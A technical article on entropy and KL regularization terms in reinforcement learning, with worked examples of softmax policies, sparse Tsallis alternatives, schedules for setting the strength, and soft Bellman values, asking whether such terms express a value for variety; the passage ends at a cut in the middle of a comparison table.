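# Entropy terms in reward maximization and whether they express a value for variety

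## What an entropy term is and what people use it for

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. An entropy term is a quantity that designers add to that score to make the program's choices less predictable. A program that maximizes expected score alone can always settle on one best action, but with an entropy term it does best by choosing its actions with some randomness.

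Engineers usually add the entropy term for practical reasons, such as getting a program to try more options while it learns. The formula can also be read literally, to mean that unpredictability is worth something in itself. Both readings are consistent with the mathematics, so choosing between them requires looking at how people use the term.

### Reward, policy and the single best action

Suppose a program orders lunch for an office. The program is the agent, each dish it could order is an action, and the rating the staff give the meal, from 0 to 10, is the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, say a month of lunches. Many systems discount later rewards, so a good meal next week counts slightly less than one today. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always curry" is a policy, and so is "on cold days, soup with probability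 0.7 and curry with probability 0.3". The second is a mixture, because it gives positive probability to more than one action.

Suppose the staff rate curry 8 on average, soup 7 and salad 5, regardless of what they ate the day before. A policy that orders the three with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected reward of 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.1, while always ordering curry gives 8. No policy can do better, because expected reward is a weighted average of the three ratings and cannot exceed the highest. Expected reward is also linear in the probabilities, so shifting probability from soup to curry raises it at the same rate no matter how much has already been shifted. Maximizing it therefore means ordering curry every day.

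If soup also rated 8, every split between curry and soup would give 8 as well, so the agent would have no reason to mix or to avoid mixing. "Always curry" would still be a solution.

The same holds for long sequences of decisions. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) starts from the standard result that some deterministic policy always maximizes expected return in a fully observed Markov decision process, a model in which the agent sees everything that bears on what happens next. But an agent that cannot see the whole situation, or that faces an opponent who can predict its actions, may do better by randomizing.

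### Entropy, KL divergence and the new objective

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy π in a given situation it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

where the sum runs over the actions a and ln is the natural logarithm. A certain choice has entropy 0. A 90/10 split between two dishes has entropy 0.33, an even split has ln 2, or 0.69, and an even split among three has ln 3, or 1.10. The measure takes no account of quality. Low entropy in a language model means that the model finds its own continuations predictable, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, and that is no sign that they are right.

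KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution departs from another. In reinforcement learning the comparison is usually with a reference policy π_ref, often a frozen copy of the model before reward training:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π_ref(a)].

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference agree. If the reference splits evenly between curry and soup, a 90/10 policy has a divergence of 0.37, which is the difference between the even split's entropy and its own (0.69 − 0.33, allowing for rounding). If the reference is also 90/10, that policy's divergence is zero and an even split's is 0.51.

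An entropy-augmented objective adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ].

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ the action, r the reward and E the average over everything that might happen. The strength α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth, and as α goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one. With α = 1 in the lunch example, always ordering curry still scores 8, but ordering curry nine times in ten and soup otherwise scores about 8.2 (7.9 from average reward plus 0.33 from entropy). The best policy is a softmax policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(value/α). As Eysenbach and Levine note, this policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

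The KL version replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty, so that the agent maximizes expected reward minus α times the divergence from the reference policy. Splitting the logarithm shows that this penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus of strength α plus a bonus for choosing actions that the reference policy makes likely. The second bonus is constant if the reference is uniform, which leaves only the entropy to matter. It matters a great deal when the reference is a language model, because most strings of words are gibberish and the model gives them very low probability.

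### How the term came into use

Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried several versions of an early policy-gradient method, which shifts a policy's probabilities toward actions that have brought more reward. A version with an entropy-maximization strategy did especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the idea to Williams and Peng and uses it as a small bonus in training agents to play video games. A separate line of work began with prediction. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to infer what taxi drivers care about from GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. Many probability distributions over routes fit such data equally well, and they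 picked the one with the highest entropy. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the method to cases where the decision-maker learns how things turn out only along the way.

The two lines of work met in robot control. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) introduced soft Q-learning, which trains neural networks on the full objective above and so gives the agent a reason to reach situations where it will have high entropy later. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster and more stable algorithm that outperformed the leading alternatives on the harder simulated tasks. KL terms have a separate history, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces from control theory in the mid-2000s to the training of language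 models. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) used a KL term to keep a reward-trained sequence model close to the original. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) did the same with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did so with larger models.

### Four readings of one formula

Read literally, the objective expresses a value for variety. It ranks the more random of two policies with the same return higher, and α sets how much return a unit of entropy is worth. Some papers describe the objective in similar terms. The soft actor-critic abstract gives the aim as succeeding at the task "while acting as randomly as possible", and the 2017 soft Q-learning paper describes policies that try to learn every way of performing a task. But in the 2017 paper, Haarnoja and colleagues give only practical reasons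 for wanting such policies. They make a good starting point for learning more specific skills, explore better, and give a robot more options for recovering from a disturbance.

Most practitioners treat the term as a training aid. A learner that commits early to a decent action may never discover a better one, and *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* included the bonus in its A3C algorithm because it discouraged this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that entropy smooths the optimization by preventing very sharp policies early on. Eysenbach and Levine are unconvinced by the smoothing argument because it doesn't explain why solving a smooth but wrong problem should yield a good solution to the original one. The term is also not always needed. In language-model training, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds strong results both with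 and without explicit entropy bonuses, and *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) still considers entropy's effect on quality and stability an open question.

The term may also protect against uncertainty about the reward. If the lunch ratings might be wrong, ordering only curry relies entirely on one estimate. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximizing reward plus entropy is optimal for certain problems in which the agent does not know the true reward or an adversary picks it. KL terms address a related problem. A reward model, the network that stands in for human judges during training, is reliable only on text similar to its own training data, and the KL penalty keeps the output of the model being trained close to such text.

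Finally, the formula may describe noisy choosers without recommending how anyone should choose. In the taxi study, routes with equal reward get equal probability, and probability rises exponentially with reward. Ziebart and colleagues chose the maximum-entropy distribution because it adds no preferences beyond those the data imply, so the entropy reflects what the modeller does not know and is not evidence that the drivers enjoy variety. The guarantee that Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 also concerns the forecaster, since it shows that the distribution minimizes the worst-case error in predicting what the chooser will do.

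A single term can serve several of these purposes at once. Ziegler and colleagues say their KL term acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and forms part of the task definition when the model continues a text in a given style. Human judges rated the style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. This last purpose does build a value into the objective, but that value is resemblance to ordinary prose, which favours variety only as far as ordinary prose is varied.

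### Three tests

Three questions help to tell the readings apart, because each reading predicts different answers.

| Reading | Does the term stay when nothing is left to learn and the reward is known to be right? | Does it count when success is judged? | Does it respond to differences that matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for variety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training aid | No | No | Only where that helps learning |
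| Protection against uncertainty | No | Yes, if the judging includes the bad cases | Only to how actions fare if the reward is wrong |
| Description of noisy choosers | Yes, while the choosers stay noisy | Only as accuracy of prediction | Not necessarily |

If the lunch program had ten years of ratings that captured exactly what the office cares about, a designer who still kept the entropy term would either want randomness for its own sake or have forgotten to remove it. In practice, designers often do remove it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes training a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries with a KL term whose strength fell from 0.005 to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. Accuracy was about 2% higher than in a run with no KL term, and entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 rather than to 0.10. By the time the term was removed, it had already slowed the early loss of entropy.

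However, the fact that an entropy term stays in the objective proves little by itself, because the term may only add noise. *Action-Space Entropy Regularization in Bayesian Markowitz* (2026) analyses an investor who is unsure how well an asset will perform and whose objective keeps an entropy term. The investor gets the same information from the market whatever they hold, so randomizing the holdings doesn't help them learn. It gives no real protection either, because the added noise is symmetric and can deepen a loss as easily as soften one.

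What researchers measure after training helps show how they judge success. Soft actor-critic trains a random policy, but Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated it using its average action, which generally earned a higher return, and their performance curves plot only reward. Eysenbach and Levine find this practice common in the literature and take it as a sign that researchers don't really want the random policy. Benchmarks conventionally score only reward, which weakens the inference a little. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shows the same pattern in an evaluation the researchers designed themselves. Its KL term was partly meant to stop the policy "collapsing to a single mode", but for the final human comparisons the researchers had every model always pick its most likely next word, because that gave better summaries than random sampling.

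Entropy is worst at capturing differences that matter, because its formula contains only probabilities and nothing about what the actions are. If a lunch menu lists the same tomato soup under two names, tossing a coin between the two listings gives 0.69 units of entropy, the same as tossing a coin between curry and salad. *SAGE* (2026) derives a matching result for language models trained with a KL term. Adding an entropy bonus takes the distribution that the KL term alone would produce, raises every probability to the same power below one, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the KL term alone gave two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an entropy bonus as strong as the KL term would make them 0.67 and 0.33. The bonus flattens the distribution without changing the order of the answers, and its effect is the same whether the second answer is a new idea or the first one reworded.

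## How the term's strength sets the mixture in a single decision

When an agent makes one decision with known rewards, it has nothing to explore and no future to plan for. An entropy term still makes it randomize, and how much it randomizes depends on the term's strength, α, relative to the differences between rewards.

### Deriving the softmax policy

Suppose the agent chooses among n actions, where action a pays reward r(a) and the policy gives it probability p(a). The agent maximizes

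J(p) = Σ p(a) r(a) − α Σ p(a) ln p(a),

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra variable μ that charges for any violation of the constraint:

L = Σ p(a) r(a) − α Σ p(a) ln p(a) − μ (Σ p(a) − 1).

At the best policy, a tiny change in any one probability leaves L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to each p(a) is zero:

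r(a) − α ln p(a) − α − μ = 0.

Solving for p(a) gives exp(r(a)/α) times a factor that is the same for every action. That factor only has to make the probabilities add up to one, so

p(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(b)/α), summed over all the actions b.

This is the softmax policy. To find its score, take the logarithm, which gives ln p(a) = r(a)/α − ln Z, and substitute it into J. The reward terms cancel, leaving

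J = α ln Z = α ln Σ exp(r(b)/α).

This quantity, the soft value of the decision, is a smoothed maximum. The sum is between one and n times its largest term, so the soft value lies between the highest reward and the highest reward plus α ln n. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2017) gives the same pair of formulas for multi-step problems, with long-run values in place of rewards.

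The same substitution works for any policy p and gives J(p) = α ln Z − α KL(p ‖ softmax). The softmax policy is therefore the only optimum, and any other policy scores lower by α times its KL divergence from the softmax policy. The derivation barely changes with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. *Reinforcement Learning With Sparse-Executing Actions via Sparsity Regularization* (2021) sets the same kind of derivative to zero, which makes each action's probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r(a)/α).

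### Three actions at four strengths

Suppose one action pays 1.0, a second pays 0.9 and a third pays nothing. The table shows the best policy at four strengths.

| α | Action paying 1.0 | Action paying 0.9 | Action paying 0 | Expected reward | Entropy | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% | 0.973 | 0.583 | 1.031 |
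| 1 | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% | 0.798 | 1.023 | 1.821 |
| 10 | 34.5% | 34.2% | 31.3% | 0.653 | 1.098 | 11.629 |

The pattern follows from the odds between two actions. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels Z and leaves exp((r(a) − r(b))/α), so a reward gap of α gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 10α gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. At α = 0.1, the rewards of the first two actions differ by α and the third is 10α below the best, so the agent mixes the two good actions and almost never takes the worthless one. At α = 10, all the gaps are small compared with α, and the agent takes the worthless action nearly a third of the time. The soft value is then 11.6, although no action has a reward above 1, because almost all of it comes from entropy.

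The odds depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the mixture unchanged. But multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the mixture as dividing α by ten. In the lunch example, with curry rated 8, soup 7 and salad 5, an agent with α = 1 orders curry about 71% of the time. If the staff give every dish two extra points, that percentage stays the same. If they express the same tastes on a scale of 0 to 100, rating the dishes 80, 70 and 50, the agent orders curry 99.995% of the time.

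*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) treats this sensitivity as a serious practical problem. Reward sizes differ between tasks and change during training as the policy improves, so a strength that suits one task or stage may not suit another. The sensitivity is also a problem for anyone who reads α as a taste for variety. "One unit of entropy is worth one unit of reward" states a preference only if the unit of reward means something, and many designers choose reward scales for convenience.

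### Strength as a price

For each level of entropy, a softmax policy achieves the highest expected reward of any policy with at least that much entropy. If another policy had the same entropy as a softmax policy and more reward, it would also have a higher J, which the derivation rules out.

The slope of the frontier is −α. As α rises, expected reward falls at a rate of V/α², where V is the variance of the reward under the current policy, and entropy rises at a rate of V/α³. The ratio of these rates is α, so a small increase in entropy lowers expected reward by about α times that increase. At α = 0.1, for instance, raising entropy by 0.01 lowers expected reward by about 0.001.

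Each additional unit of entropy reduces reward by more as entropy increases along the frontier. In the three-action example, the first 0.58 units of entropy reduce reward by only 0.027, because the agent gets them by mixing two actions of nearly equal worth. The next 0.44 units reduce it by 0.175, since they require taking the worthless action fairly often. Going from α = 1 to α = 10 then adds just 0.075 units of entropy and reduces reward by another 0.145, or almost 2 units of reward per unit of entropy.

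When two actions tie for best, mixing them loses no reward, and any positive α, however small, makes the agent choose them with equal probability, as Liu, Liu and Gu (2020) note in *Soft Q Network*. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) prove more generally that as α goes to zero, the policy approaches the optimal policy closest to the reference policy. In a single decision with a uniform reference, that is an even split among the best actions. A vanishingly small entropy term therefore breaks ties in favour of randomness without reducing reward.

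### How much reward the mixture can lose

The loss from the entropy term has a simple upper limit. A policy that always takes the best action has zero entropy, so its J is just the highest reward, r_max. The softmax policy maximizes J and must score at least as much:

E[r] + α H ≥ r_max.

Moving E[r] to the other side shows that the lost reward, r_max − E[r], is at most αH. Entropy over n actions cannot exceed ln n, so the loss is at most α ln n. In the example, α = 0.1 gives a limit of 0.110 and an actual loss of 0.027. At α = 10 the limit is 11, which adds no information because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway.

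For small α, the true loss is far below the limit. Müller and Cayci prove that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/α, at a rate set by the gap between the optimal actions and the best of the others. In the example, the limit at α = 0.01 is 0.011, but the loss is only 0.0000045 because the agent takes the second action about once in 22,000 decisions.

With the same α, an agent takes the best action less often when there are many worse ones. If one action out of three gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, an agent with α = 0.1 takes the good action more than 99.99% of the time. If one action out of 100,000 gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, the same agent takes the good action only 18% of the time. Each bad action is as unlikely as before relative to the good one, but there are so many that the agent takes one of them 82% of the time.

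Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, argues that this is why entropy bonuses have done little for language models, which choose each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of that size. For a single decision, Shen's limit on the loss from the bonus is α ln(n/m), where m is the number of optimal actions. The argument above gives the same limit when the comparison is with an even split among the m best actions, which has entropy ln m and loses no reward. In Shen's simulated problem with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus improved results when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one was. Shen's remedy is to compute the entropy over only the most probable words, so that the bonus no longer favours the thousands of continuations that make no sense. Another remedy is to keep α very small, as language-model training usually does.

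Müller and Cayci's proof also implies that a mixture alone does not show that an agent values entropy. They compare the entropy-regularized optimum with a learner that maximizes reward alone, starting from the reference policy and improving by an idealized form of natural policy gradient, a common training method. In a single decision, this learner changes each action's probability at a rate equal to the probability times the difference between the action's reward and the current average. After training for time t, its policy is exactly the optimal policy for an agent with an entropy term of strength 1/t. So a learner with no entropy term that starts from an even split reaches the 73/27 mixture at t = 10, where its policy matches the optimum for an entropy term of strength 0.1, and then moves towards always taking the best action.

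### Bad actions and sparse alternatives

Even at α = 0.1, the softmax policy takes the worthless action in the example about once in 30,000 decisions. That hardly matters when the decision is what to have for lunch, but it would matter if the action swung a robot arm towards a person.

No action ever drops out, because of the shape of the entropy formula near zero. An action with probability p contributes −p ln p to the entropy, and the slope of this contribution, −ln p − 1, grows without limit as p approaches zero. Giving an action a tiny probability therefore always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the expected reward, no matter how bad the action is. Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that every action gets some probability if the regularizer's slope at zero is infinite, while a finite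 slope allows the best policy to leave actions out. In the finite case, the policy narrows to a single action as α goes to zero, provided there are no ties. They also show that adding even a little Shannon entropy, the kind used so far, to a regularizer with a finite slope gives every action some probability again.

Tsallis entropy is a family of measures with an adjustable index q. It includes Shannon entropy as the limit when q approaches 1. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the index as a dial running from policies that use every action, through sparse policies at q = 2, to greedy ones when q is large. Lee and colleagues worked with q = 2, where the bonus is α times ½(1 − Σ p(a)²). An action's contribution to this bonus has a slope of only ½ at zero, and the best policy is

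p(a) = max( (r(a) − c)/α, 0 ),

with c set so that the probabilities add up to one. Any action that pays less than c gets no probability at all. In the three-action example, the second action stays out until α exceeds 0.1 and the third until α exceeds 1.9. At α = 1 the probabilities are 55%, 45% and zero.

Lee and colleagues prove that the loss in a single decision is at most α(n − 1)/(2n), which stays below α/2 for any number of actions n, while the bound for Shannon entropy grows with ln n. They found the same pattern in the actual losses in a simulated driving problem. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) also finds that the potential advantage over softmax grows with the number of actions.

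These comparisons use the same α for both measures, but the same α produces much less randomness with the q = 2 measure, because over three actions that measure cannot exceed 0.33, while Shannon entropy can reach 1.10. A fairer test is to compare policies with the same Shannon entropy. The 55/45/0 mixture has an entropy of 0.69 and an expected reward of 0.955. A softmax policy with α = 0.2 has the same entropy and an expected reward of 0.958, even though it takes the worthless action 0.4% of the time. The softmax policy has to do at least as well, because softmax policies achieve the highest expected reward possible at a given Shannon entropy. The sparse policy's advantages are that it never takes actions below the cutoff and that a large number of bad options cannot draw most of the probability away from the good ones. In the problem with 100,000 actions, the sparse policy at α = 0.1 takes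 the good action every time.

The disadvantage is that an agent cannot learn about actions it never takes. Lee and colleagues tested 27 combinations of exploration methods, learning rules and strengths on two simulated control tasks. Four of the five best algorithms for balancing a pendulum explored with the sparse policy, and none of the five best for reaching with a robot arm explored with softmax. But *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) reports that methods of this kind typically perform worse than their Shannon counterparts because they explore too little. Both findings are plausible, because dropping an action saves time if its low estimated value is correct, but keeps the agent from discovering the error if the estimate is wrong.

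The Shannon form is odd as a statement of value because it implies that some chance of any disaster, however terrible, is better than none, for the sake of slightly more unpredictability. The sparse form is closer to what people usually mean by liking variety, which is switching among options that are all good enough. But its proponents, too, give practical reasons for it. Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use the example of a self-driving car that knows several good routes and can change to another when the first is blocked.

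### How practitioners set the strength

The simplest method is to fix the entropy coefficient, α, throughout training. A designer who thought a unit of entropy was worth a certain amount of reward would do this, with α as the exchange rate. In practice, α usually comes from trial and error. Haarnoja and colleagues tuned a fixed α separately for each simulated task in one version of their algorithm, which they judged by its returns. An α chosen because it led to high returns reflects how much randomness helped the learner, not how much randomness is worth. A constant can also stop working partway through training. In one of Shen's language-model runs with a constant entropy bonus, entropy held steady at first, then began to swing widely after step 200, while performance levelled off.

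Annealing starts with a high α and lowers it towards zero, so the agent ends with an almost ordinary objective. Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, derive a schedule from the physics of slow cooling. It lowers α gradually while the agent's rewards fluctuate a lot and faster once they settle. On a simulated walking humanoid, the schedule outperformed soft actor-critic's automatic tuning, which cut α quickly, produced a nearly deterministic policy and then had to raise α again. Annealing is hard to reconcile with valuing entropy for itself, since the designer plans from the start to stop rewarding it. Only the even split between tied actions can remain at the end.

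The third method sets a target for entropy and adjusts α to meet it. Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the usual objective with a constrained one, in which the agent maximizes expected return while keeping its average entropy at or above the target. The Lagrange multiplier for this constraint is α. After each batch of experience, the algorithm raises α if entropy is below the target and lowers it if entropy is above. Because the target applies to the average, the agent can be more random where the best action is unclear and less random where it is obvious.

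In the three-action example, a target of 0.583 makes α settle at 0.1 and produces the 73/27 mixture. If all rewards become ten times larger, α rises to 1 and the mixture stays the same, which solves the scaling problem. But the agent no longer trades reward for entropy at a fixed rate. It gives up as much reward as it must to reach the required entropy, and none to go beyond it. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) makes a similar criticism, that automatic tuning holds entropy at the lower limit instead of maximizing it. The paper's alternative pushes entropy above the limit where possible. In simulations it coped better with disturbances than the standard version but sometimes did worse when there were none, and the extra entropy seems to explain both results.

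A target can also be impossible to meet. Three actions allow at most 1.10 units of entropy, so with a target of 1.2 the algorithm would raise α forever, and the policy would approach an even three-way split with an expected reward of 0.63. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) warns of this runaway growth, which can also happen when an agent gets stuck in situations that offer few actions. *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026) caps α at 1 to prevent it.

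The choice of target is mostly a rule of thumb. Robots choose continuous quantities such as joint movements, and the entropy of these choices can be negative. A uniform choice from an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is below zero when w is less than 1. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target to minus the number of dimensions, or −6 for a simulated robot with six controls. That is as much randomness as choosing each control uniformly from about 18% of its range. *FastDSAC* (2026) found this too little for a simulated humanoid that plays basketball with 61 controls. Some runs got stuck at returns of about 300, and the average ended near 650. The paper instead uses a target of zero, equivalent to choosing each control uniformly from half its range, so that the learner has enough room to explore before it settles on a behavior. The test covered only three runs per setting, but it shows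 that the target's purpose is to keep the learner exploring.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, observe that automatic tuning typically lowers α from a large starting value to a small one, which gradually moves the agent from exploring to using what it has learned. Target tuning then behaves much like annealing, except that some entropy remains at the end. The remaining entropy is weak evidence of a value for variety, because the constraint applies whether or not the entropy still helps.

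Some newer methods for language models tie the entropy bonus more closely to what the model still has to learn. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) sets its target entropy somewhat below the model's entropy at the start of training, since starting levels vary widely between models and datasets. It also applies the bonus only to questions the model often gets wrong, and not to those it usually answers correctly, where favoring variety would sacrifice the least reward.

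## How the term values future choices

When an agent makes a series of decisions, the entropy term affects where it goes as well as how randomly it acts. The full objective also counts the entropy of later choices, so an agent that plans ahead will give up some reward to reach places where it has many acceptable actions. Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) call this a crucial difference between the full objective and methods that only randomize the current choice.

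### The soft Bellman equations

A Bellman equation expresses the worth of a situation in terms of the situations that can follow it. In the ordinary version, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards, and the value of the situation, V(s), is the highest Q(s, a) on offer. The soft version is a pair of equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

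V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Here s′ is the next situation, the sum runs over the available actions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. The equation for Q has the same form as in the ordinary version. The equation for V replaces the maximum with the smoothed maximum from the single-decision case, using long-run values instead of immediate rewards. The best policy is again a softmax, π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

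The equations follow from solving the problem backwards. At the last step the agent faces a single decision, and the most it can score is α ln Σ exp(r/α). One step earlier, each action brings an immediate reward and leads to a last-step situation whose soft value the agent can already calculate. The immediate reward plus the discounted soft value then replaces r in the same formula, and the process repeats back to the first step.

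If there is no last step, the agent can begin with any guess for V and apply the two equations repeatedly. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that this converges to the right values. If every Q is wrong by at most some amount, the smoothed maximum is wrong by at most the same amount, and multiplying by γ then shrinks the error on each pass. As α goes to zero, the two equations reduce to the usual Bellman equation.

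### The bonus for having options

Suppose a situation offers n actions, each with the same long-run value v. Its soft value is

V = α ln(n exp(v/α)) = v + α ln n.

The agent therefore values the situation α ln n more than any single action in it. Two equally good options add a bonus of 0.69α, ten add 2.30α and a hundred add 4.61α. The bonus does not depend on v, so it is the same for ten excellent options as for ten useless ones. Duplicates of the same option also count toward n.

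Adding an action raises the soft value even if the new action is worse than the existing one. If a situation has one action and a designer adds another that is worse by d, the increase is α ln(1 + exp(−d/α)), which is positive however large d is. At α = 0.5, adding an action that is worse by 1 raises the soft value by 0.06.

The entropy bonus can outweigh real reward. Suppose a robot must choose between two rooms. The first has one button, which gives a reward of 1, and the second has ten buttons, which give no reward. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, the first room has a soft value of 1 and the second has a soft value of 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15. The robot therefore chooses the second room 58% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.42 instead of the 1 it would get by always choosing the first.

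The two rooms tie at α = 1/ln 10, or about 0.43, and below that the robot favors the paying button. Its preference also depends on the number of worthless buttons. At α = 0.5, the robot prefers the worthless room if it has at least eight buttons, while at α = 0.1 the room would need more than 22,000.

We can also see this by counting complete paths. When each action has only one possible result and there is no discounting, the agent gives each path a probability proportional to exp(total reward/α). The path to the rewarded button has a weight of e², or about 7.4, and each of the ten other paths has a weight of 1. The rewarded path is by far the most likely single path, but the agent is more likely to take one of the others. Haarnoja and colleagues likewise note that the objective maximizes the entropy of the whole distribution over paths.

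The bonus also accumulates. An agent that has n equally good options at every step, forever, earns α ln n/(1 − γ) from entropy alone. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, endless access to two buttons that give no reward is worth 6.9, so the agent would turn down a one-time reward of 6 if taking it ended the run.

People usually keep options open because they may later learn which one they prefer. Someone who delays booking a holiday, for example, may learn next week that they would rather go to the mountains. But the robot in the corridor already knows that none of the ten buttons gives any reward, so it would learn nothing by going to them. If the objective describes what the robot values, then the robot values having many possible actions, regardless of whether any of them is worth taking.

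### The same mixture with a different value for options

An agent can randomize in exactly this way without placing any value on having more options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, study agents who choose at random over several periods. They replace entropy, H, with H − κ ln n, where n is the number of options on the menu and κ measures what they call choice aversion. Their model fixes α at 1. With a general strength, the soft value becomes

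V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α) − ακ ln n.

Once the agent faces a particular menu, n is fixed, so the adjustment lowers every policy's score by the same amount and the best mixture is the same for every κ. The value of κ matters only one step earlier, when the agent chooses which menu to face. A menu of n equally good options earns a bonus of (1 − κ)α ln n.

With κ = 0, the term is ordinary entropy, and adding any option raises the value of the choice. With κ = 1, the bonus for having several equally good options disappears. Entropy minus ln n is the negative of the KL divergence from an even split, so the penalty grows as the agent moves further from choosing evenly. A new option then raises the value only if the agent would choose it more often than it would under an even split.

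Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that when the menu has one item, the agent wants a second only if it would choose that second item with probability above 1 − 2^(−κ). The threshold is zero for κ = 0, 29% for κ = 0.5, 50% for κ = 1 and 75% for κ = 2.

One of their examples is a school leaver who can either start work and have one job available later, or go to college and then choose between two jobs. Suppose college is as pleasant as early work and all three jobs are equally good. With almost no discounting, a student with κ = 0 goes to college two times in three, a student with κ = 1 goes half the time, and a student with κ = 2 goes one time in three. After college, all three students are equally likely to choose either job, so an observer who saw only graduates choosing jobs could not tell the students apart.

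Another example is a reader deciding whether to subscribe to a magazine. Without a subscription, the reader decides whether to buy each issue and skips one in five, regardless of κ. A subscription removes that choice. Leaving price aside, the reader is more likely to subscribe if κ is above 0.32 and more likely to keep buying single issues if it is below.

The parameter also affects when the agent wants to decide. An agent with κ = 0 benefits from choosing and, because of discounting, wants to choose as early as possible. An agent with κ of 1 or more treats choosing as a burden and puts it off.

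Observed mixing shows how the options compare with one another, relative to α, but not whether the agent values having them. Fudenberg and Strzalecki split their adjusted entropy into two parts. One is (1 − κ) times entropy, which they interpret as a desire for randomization, and the other is −κ times the KL divergence from an even split, which they interpret as the cost of paying attention. The same mixture can come from a person who likes being unpredictable, a person who finds careful choice tiring, or a person who always picks the best option but whose tastes change slightly in ways nobody else sees. For the third person, a longer menu is worth more only because it gives them a better chance of finding something they want. Choices between menus can identify κ if the rest of the model is right, but several explanations for its value remain.

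Engineers make this adjustment with κ = 1 when they replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy. The two terms differ only by α ln n at each step, which does not affect the agent's choices if every policy faces the same number of actions for the same number of steps. Otherwise, the entropy bonus rewards the agent for having more actions available and for taking more steps, and the KL penalty does not. In the corridor, a robot with the KL penalty assigns zero value to the room with ten unrewarded buttons and goes to the rewarded button 88% of the time.

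### Entropy cost and entropy reward

A designer can also remove the bonus for future options by leaving future entropy out of the value estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains an actor, which represents the policy, and a critic, which estimates Q, and entropy can enter the training of either one. Yu and colleagues use "entropy cost" for entropy that affects only the actor's choice of policy at the current step, and "entropy reward" for entropy that the critic counts as future reward. The A3C algorithm uses only the entropy cost, while standard SAC uses both.

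An agent with only the entropy cost still randomizes. It values a future situation by the reward it expects to collect there while acting at random, and adds nothing for the randomness itself. The table compares the three approaches at α = 0.5 for an agent with one decision left after it enters the room.

| Room | Value with entropy reward (κ = 0) | Value with κ = 1 | Value with entropy cost only |
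|---|---|---|---|
| One button paying 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten buttons paying 0 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One button paying 1 and one paying 0 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

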